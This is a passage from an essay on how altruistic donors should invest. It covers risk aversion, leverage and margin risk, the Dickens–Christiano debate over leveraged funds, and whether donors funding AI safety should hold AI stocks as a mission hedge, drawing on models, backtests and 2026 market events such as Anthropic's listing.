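People's saving rates suggest a much lower η. Someone with a high η gets little from extra money once she is richer, so if she expects to be richer later, she has less reason to save. Trammell calculates that typical saving rates fit an η of about 1.1 (or 9.5, which economists usually dismiss as too extreme). But someone with an η of 1.1 should have about 230% of her wealth in stocks. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott described this mismatch in 1985. Economists call it the equity premium puzzle because the equity premium (the extra average return of stocks over safe assets) seems too large for people to hold so many bonds.

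If most people are too cautious, donors shouldn't copy them. But the formula may leave out good reasons for caution, and some of those would apply to donors too.

The formula ignores sudden crashes, which are much more common than upward jumps of a similar size. Crashes hurt a donor's portfolio as much as anyone else's.

Some of the problems households face when they cut spending also apply to donors. A family that loses income may have to pay to move to a smaller home, and a charity that loses funding has to lay off staff and break up projects. Donors who care about this will want to give steady amounts. They can partly do so by keeping a reserve and spreading windfalls over several years, so the need for steady giving is a better reason to hold a few years' grants in cash than to keep 40% of a long-term fund in bonds.

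Another explanation is that people hate to fall behind their neighbors. This seems less relevant to giving, although Trammell thinks donors may care about their relative influence. He also suggests that new products give people a reason to keep some money safe, because the first purchase of something like a computer matters most. Similarly, the first donations to a new charitable project may matter most. In his model, the puzzle disappears if the range of products grows by just 0.5% a year, but he doesn't think new products are the main cause of the puzzle.

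None of this determines exactly how far a donor should depart from 60%. Trammell guesses that donors in effective altruism should take only slightly more risk than individuals do, as most large foundations do. The explanations that clearly apply to donors are reasons to use less leverage than the table suggests, but they don't show that η is as high as 4.25.

### Leverage in practice

A borrower who is right about long-run returns can still lose her money in the short run. When her own share of a margin account falls too low, the broker demands more cash and sells her investments if she can't provide it. American rules set the usual minimum at 25%, which an investor at 2:1 leverage reaches when her holdings fall by a third. The S&P 500 fell 34% in about five weeks in early 2020 and then recovered within months, so a forced sale at the bottom would have been very costly. Some accounts allow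 leverage of more than 6:1, and at 6:1 a fall of a sixth wipes out the investor's entire stake.

An investor in a fund that borrows on her behalf faces no margin calls and can't lose more than she puts in. One such fund, NTSX, holds about $90 of American stocks and $60 of bond futures for each $100 invested, a leverage ratio of 1.5:1. Futures are contracts to trade an asset later at a price set now, and the interest built into them is usually close to the safe rate. Newer "return-stacking" funds add other strategies, such as managed futures, on top of a full holding of stocks.

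But the added asset must earn more than the fund's fees and borrowing costs. Dickens held no ordinary bonds in 2020 because he expected to borrow at about one percentage point above short-term interest rates, which was more than the bonds would earn. His essay *Asset Allocation and Leverage for Altruists with Constraints* concludes that realistic costs lower the optimal amount of leverage only a little. That is plausible for the high-return strategies he favors but much less plausible for an ordinary index fund.

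The expected return is also uncertain. In the formula, holding twice the Merton share is exactly as bad as holding no stocks, and holding more than that is worse. A donor who expects stocks to beat her loan rate by 5 points when the true figure is 2.5 will therefore hold twice the right share and do no better than if she held no stocks. Holding half the Merton share gives up only a quarter of the benefit, so it is a sensible precaution. Dickens suggests something similar, which would reduce the leverage of his global portfolio to 1.7:1. He also wrote that he would probably not use as much leverage as his calculations support.

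Dickens's highest leverage figures come from a fund called VMOT, which buys stocks that are cheap or have recently risen and reduces its exposure when markets trend downwards. In a backtest, which applies a strategy to past prices, it returned 17.4% a year from 1992 to 2017, while American and European stocks returned 9.3%. Dickens cut this to about 9% after inflation and costs. With logarithmic utility, that justified leverage of 6.1:1, or 7.8:1 when combined with managed futures.

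Christiano liked the general argument for leverage but called these return estimates "insane" and said anyone who used 8:1 leverage would go broke. By spring 2020 VMOT had lost about 20% in three years, whereas Dickens's numbers implied a gain of 27%. Dickens answered that 8:1 was the output of a simplified model and not a recommendation, that markets produce extreme results more often than a bell curve suggests, and that such strategies often do badly for years. Christiano replied that no distribution could give a result that far below the average more than an 18% chance.

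When Dickens returned to the question in late 2022, VMOT had lagged a global stock index by about 8 percentage points a year since its launch. By his rough calculation, this multiplied the odds that the strategy worked by 0.39. He still expected cheap stocks to do well, since their profits had held up and they had lagged mainly because investors were paying ever more for expensive stocks. But he conceded that he had underestimated volatility. If VMOT returned 6%, a more cautious figure he had mentioned in 2020, with a volatility of 16%, the leverage for a logarithmic donor would drop from 6.1:1 to about 2.5:1, even before loan costs.

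Taxes lower the return further. They shrink gains and losses alike, so a donor could undo their effect with more leverage if borrowing were free, but lenders charge interest. Foundations mostly avoid these taxes. Smaller donors can use a donor-advised fund, an account for money already committed to charity, but these funds typically charge around 0.6% a year and offer few investments.

Shulman, who had made the early case for risk in careers, welcomed Dickens's argument in 2020 and agreed that donors should take more risk than people saving for retirement. But he worried that many readers might borrow without watching their accounts and lose money they would otherwise have given away. If some ruined their finances, people would blame effective altruism, and the movement might attract fewer new donors. Those donors' future gifts could be worth more than any extra return on today's investments.

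## Whether donors worried about AI should hold AI stocks

Donors who fund AI safety, meaning work to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, have three reasons to consider AI stocks, which are often confused. First, a donor may expect her money to do more good if AI advances quickly, and so want to be richer in that case. This strategy, called mission hedging, can make sense even if AI stocks earn no more than other stocks on average. Second, she may think the market underestimates AI, which is a reason for any investor to buy, including one who gives only to malaria charities. Third, she may want more risk and a higher expected return. This reason is weak because AI stocks are a concentrated holding, and an index fund with leverage suits her better if she can borrow cheaply.

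### Having more money when it does more good

Christiano's 2013 essay touched on mission hedging, the idea that an altruist should prefer investments that pay off in the outcomes where her cause can make better use of money. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran named the strategy and published a formal argument for it in 2019. If a harmful industry's growth raises both its share price and the good a foundation can do by opposing it, the foundation should own more of that industry than an investor who cares only about profit.

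Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to other causes. In his example, a climate foundation has $1 million to invest, and the planet is equally likely to warm by 1°C or 4°C. Fossil fuel companies do well if it warms by 4°C. The foundation spends its yearly profit on climate work, which does ten times as much good per dollar at 4°C as at 1°C.

| | 1°C | 4°C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from a diversified portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
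| Profit from fossil fuel stocks | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Healthy years of life gained per $1,000 | 10 | 100 | |
| Healthy years gained, diversified portfolio | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |
| Healthy years gained, fossil fuel stocks | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |

The fossil fuel portfolio earns 30% less on average, but spending its profits does 11% more good. If the foundation instead spent the whole endowment at the end of the year, the totals would be 58,050 healthy years with the fossil fuel portfolio and 57,750 with the other, a difference of only 0.5%.

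*When to diversify?*, an essay written around the time of FTX's collapse, turns the benefit into something a donor can compare with an ordinary return:

mission-correlated return = ρᵥ × σ × σᵥ

- σ is the volatility of the investment.
- σᵥ is the volatility of the good done per dollar, as a fraction of its average.
- ρᵥ is the correlation between the two.

If AI stocks have a volatility of 25%, the good done per dollar has a volatility of 15%, and the correlation is 0.3, the hedge is worth about 1.1 percentage points of return a year.

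One worry is that buying AI stocks helps AI companies grow. For large listed companies the effect is probably small, since other investors will buy whatever an ethical investor refuses to own. The same essay cites an estimate that a dollar invested in the average listed American company makes the company about three cents larger. Money put into a young private AI company could have a much larger effect.

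A reader of Hillebrandt's article built a simple model of investing in AI companies. The model assumes that these companies return 20% a year for ten years if transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) comes soon, and less than the global market if it doesn't. It also assumes that their average return across the two cases is no higher than the market's, that utility is logarithmic, and that money is ten times as useful if transformative AI comes soon. Under these assumptions, holding AI stocks is as good as earning an extra 2% a year.

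Another reader replied that the model ignored volatility. If the global market compounds at 5% a year with a volatility of 15%, an AI portfolio with the same average yearly return and a volatility of 30% compounds at only 1.6%. With that change, the gain of 2% became a loss of 1.1% a year. The reader was only about 60% sure of the calculation, and noted that hedging would again be the better choice if money were 100 times as useful.

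Both calculations compare putting everything in AI stocks with putting everything in the global market. In a later version of the spreadsheet, the best mix had 8.2% in AI stocks. A small holding keeps much of the benefit of the hedge and adds little volatility, so the better question is how much to hold. But the inputs were guesses, and small changes to them changed the result a lot.

### Dickens's test

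In 2022 Dickens tried to replace the guesses with data. He assumed that altruistic donors have half their money in a few concentrated holdings, such as a founder's shares, and half in diversified investments. He then asked whether donors who sell a little of the concentrated half should put the proceeds into AI stocks or into a diversified portfolio with leverage.

His main model used an η of 1.5 and assumed that the good done per dollar rises in proportion to AI progress. In it, a mix of global stocks and bonds returned 5% a year with a volatility of 9%, while AI stocks returned 7% with a volatility of 25%. A donor who could borrow at 2% and accept a volatility of 30% would earn about 12% a year on the diversified mix but only about 8% on AI stocks. For AI stocks to be the better choice, their value as a hedge had to make up for that difference of about 4 percentage points.

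AI progress has no agreed measure, so Dickens estimated its volatility in three ways. The revenue of a typical American industry, used as a proxy, had a volatility of about 18%, or 20% relative to the whole market. Scores on standard tests of AI systems between 1985 and 2019 gave 15%. Forecasts on the website Metaculus of when human-level AI would arrive gave between 4% and 9%.

He then looked for an investment that rises when AI advances. Funds of AI stocks were too new to test, so he used yearly data on semiconductor stocks, starting in 2008 or 2012 and ending in 2021.

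| Measure of AI progress | Correlation with semiconductor stocks | Correlation with the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI tests | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Progress implied by the computing power used in training | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Progress implied by the size of the models | 0.52 | 0.50 |

On two of the three measures, semiconductor stocks were hardly better than an ordinary index fund. Across all industries, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its stock returns averaged 0.21, but only 0.04 after subtracting the market as a whole.

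If AI progress had a volatility of 20%, AI stocks beat the leveraged global portfolio as long as their correlation with progress was at least 0.25. At 15% they needed a correlation of 0.3, and at 10% they needed 0.5, which Dickens considered roughly the most anyone could achieve. Below 10%, no plausible correlation was enough. In every case, AI stocks did worse than the portfolio he prefers, which holds cheap stocks and recent winners. He thought there was a 70% chance that AI safety donors should not shift money into a mission hedge such as AI stocks.

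Dickens also tried a model he called "compound-until-AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks). In it, donors' money grows until transformative AI arrives at an unknown date, and each additional dollar they spend is less likely to make it safe. The leveraged portfolio did better under every plausible set of inputs, and he could reverse the result only with absurd ones, such as a hedge with a volatility of 300%. He thought this model might be the more accurate of the two, but admitted that he had more or less made up both.

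His data stop before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI was then a small part of most technology companies' business. The data contain at most 14 yearly observations, and when he started the series in 2012 instead of 2008, the S&P 500's correlation with AI progress turned negative.

The comparison also depends on the cheap loans of 2022. Dickens found that for donors who can't use leverage, hedging beats the diversified portfolio under most reasonable inputs, because the diversified portfolio loses its main advantage. Loans now cost enough to cancel much of the gain from borrowing, which weakens his case against hedging.

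Newer data suggest that some stocks do closely follow growth in AI use. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, measured weekly growth in the use of more than 400 AI models through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many AI companies. They sorted stocks by how closely their prices had moved with that growth. Around releases of leading models, the most exposed stocks beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. The most exposed industry was retail, so a fund of famous technology companies may not be the best hedge. But growth in AI use isn't the same as progress towards dangerous AI, and OpenRouter handles only about 2% of global use.

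### Whether an AI boom means danger

A hedge has to pay off when donations are more valuable, and AI stocks may not do that. AI companies might make enormous profits because their systems do what people want, in which case money for safety would matter less. Or an AI system might cause a disaster that frightens customers and leads to strict laws, and the stocks would crash just as safety work becomes urgent.

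Suppose a dollar does one unit of good if AI stalls, three units in a dangerous boom, and half a unit in a boom where AI is under control. On average, a dollar then does more good in a boom than in a stall only if the chance that a boom is dangerous exceeds 20%. A donor who thinks the chance is lower should hold fewer AI stocks than other investors. These numbers are invented, and no good estimates exist.

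If AI improves very suddenly, a donor may also have no time to sell her shares and fund useful research. Public alarm might bring in government money, which would make her donations less valuable. Hillebrandt saw the same problem with climate change, where fossil fuel stocks could keep rising after it was too late to do much about warming.

AI stocks can also fall while AI advances. The main American index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). That November, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of the tasks AI can handle, mostly software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

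Investors were worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' win in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centers (Reuters, November 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*). Two months is too short to determine a long-run correlation, but a donor who had bought chip stocks as a hedge would have lost a quarter of her money during a period of very fast AI progress.

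### Whether AI is underpriced

Dickens's test didn't assume that the market underestimates AI, but he separately calculated how much that would matter. Even with a weak hedge, AI stocks would need to beat the market by only 1 percentage point a year to be better than the leveraged global portfolio. They would need to beat it by 3 to 10 points to match his preferred strategy. So a donor who is confident that AI is underpriced doesn't need the hedging argument to justify holding AI stocks.

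The donor also needs AI to advance slowly enough for her to sell her shares and spend the money, and she needs the profits to go to companies whose shares she can buy, not mainly to their customers or to private firms. Some people who believed this early were right. The share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, rose more than tenfold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. But after such a rise, buyers are now paying for a great deal of expected progress.

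In a 2026 update to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. They found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect human-level AI sooner.

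This makes it hard to argue that investors are ignoring AI, but it doesn't show that they price it correctly. In standard theory, yields should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, or if they fear they won't be alive to spend their savings. The fall in yields could mean that investors expect slower growth, see less chance of an extreme outcome, or think AI will enrich people who save a lot.

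### Whether hedgers already pay a premium

If many people want to own AI stocks as insurance, the share price will include a premium for that insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models how this could happen. (AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's specification.) In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total output by half but cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter, because the gains go to the owners of private AI companies. Households can't invest in those companies, so they buy listed AI stocks, whose dividends more than triple after the leap.

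| Yearly chance of the leap | Price of AI stocks per $1 of dividends | Price of other stocks per $1 of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 |

If the yearly chance of a leap is 0.5%, these prices imply that AI stocks return about 2.6 percentage points less than other stocks in every year without one. The premium is smaller if a leap could cause extinction, because investors would then receive no further dividends. If a fifth of leaps led to extinction, AI stocks in the last row would cost 1.7 times as much as other stocks per dollar of dividends, instead of twice as much.

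A safety donor who buys AI stocks at these prices gets poor value unless the hedge is worth more to her than to the typical household. It may well be worth less to her, because she needs the money before the leap, when research can still change what happens, while the household wants it afterward to replace lost income. But Chen's figures come from chosen inputs, and high prices for AI stocks could equally reflect high expected profits.

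Past returns don't show that hedgers have paid a premium. Borri and colleagues found that between January 2024 and April 2026, the stocks that moved most closely with AI use beat those that moved least closely by 0.6% a week, or more than 30% a year. Stocks that act as insurance should normally return less than others. But insurance pays well when the event it covers becomes more likely, and AI advanced a lot over that period, so the result fits Chen's model too. It would be a mistake to expect such returns to continue.

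Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted Wall Street Journal articles from a longer period, 2016 to 2025, into four kinds of news about AI risk. Only exposure to news about misinformation reliably predicted returns. So a donor can't tell from the data whether she is overpaying for a hedge.

### When other donors' money is in AI companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Before the listing, the company also promised to put at least 5% of its shares, worth roughly another $75 billion at the same valuation, into a public benefit fund (Rao 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to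 public-benefit fund*). By comparison, the concentrated investments that worried Dickens in April 2022 totaled about $30 billion for the whole effective altruism community.

It's unclear how much of this money will fund AI safety, or when. Pollard notes that charities in global health and animal welfare hope for a share, that the new donors' priorities are uncertain, and that many employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027. The value of the pledges also changes quickly. Thomas Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Fortune, December 2026) that the shares fell below their offer price within a week. By December 4 they were about 45% above it, according to another Fortune article, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. At that price, the founders' pledge would be worth about $160 billion.

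If even a modest part of this money goes to AI safety, it could become a large part of the field's funding, and the field would then already own a very large mission hedge. Dickens calculated that the best portfolio for all donors together would put between 5% and 24% of their wealth in the AI hedge, alongside a much larger diversified holding bought with borrowed money. A donor can therefore accept the argument for hedging and still conclude that other donors already hedge more than enough.

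Adding the value of the hedge to the rule for correlated donors makes this more exact. An asset is worth buying if

μ − r > (η × ρ × σ × σₓ) − (ρᵥ × σ × σᵥ)

The first bracket is the cost of owning what other donors own, and the second is the mission-correlated return with other donors' funding held fixed. The table shows how far the expected return on AI stocks must exceed the safe rate, in percentage points a year, if the stocks' volatility is 30%. For the middling hedge, the correlation with AI progress is 0.2 and the volatility of AI progress is 14%. For the strong hedge, these figures are 0.5 and 20%, the top of Dickens's ranges.

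| Other donors' money | η | No hedging value | Middling hedge | Strong hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largely AI companies (volatility 30%, correlation 0.8) | 1 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Largely AI companies | 0.375 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| Ordinary portfolio (volatility 15%, correlation 0.6) | 1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| Ordinary portfolio | 0.375 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −2.0 |

The assumptions about other donors' money are only illustrative. If AI stocks return 3 percentage points more than the safe rate, as Elm Wealth expected of global stocks in late 2025, a donor with an η of 1 should avoid them when the field's funding depends on AI companies, even if the stocks are a strong hedge. She can hold some if the other donors have ordinary portfolios. The answer also changes if η is 0.375, but that estimate comes from global health and is probably too low for AI safety.

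*When to diversify?* reached a similar position in 2022. It found that a donor who gives only to AI safety might reasonably keep 20% of her portfolio in AI stocks, but its main advice was to avoid investments that other donors already hold in large amounts. Other donors now hold so much of one AI company that this advice also applies to AI stocks held as a hedge.

Hedging could still matter more if money becomes many times more useful in a fast AI boom, as in the first reader's model. It could also matter more if most of the new wealth goes to other causes, or if its owners can't sell or give quickly enough when the field needs money. In those cases, a small donor with shares she can sell at any time would provide money that the large donors couldn't.

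Anthropic employees who plan to fund AI safety have the most reason to sell their shares when they can, because their savings, their salaries and many of their fellow donors' fortunes all depend on the same company. Donors who want some protection against fast AI without adding to this concentration could consider electricity producers, commodities and land. These might gain from an AI boom, and they tend to do well when inflation rises, which is usually bad for AI stocks. Nobody has yet tested how well they would work as a hedge.
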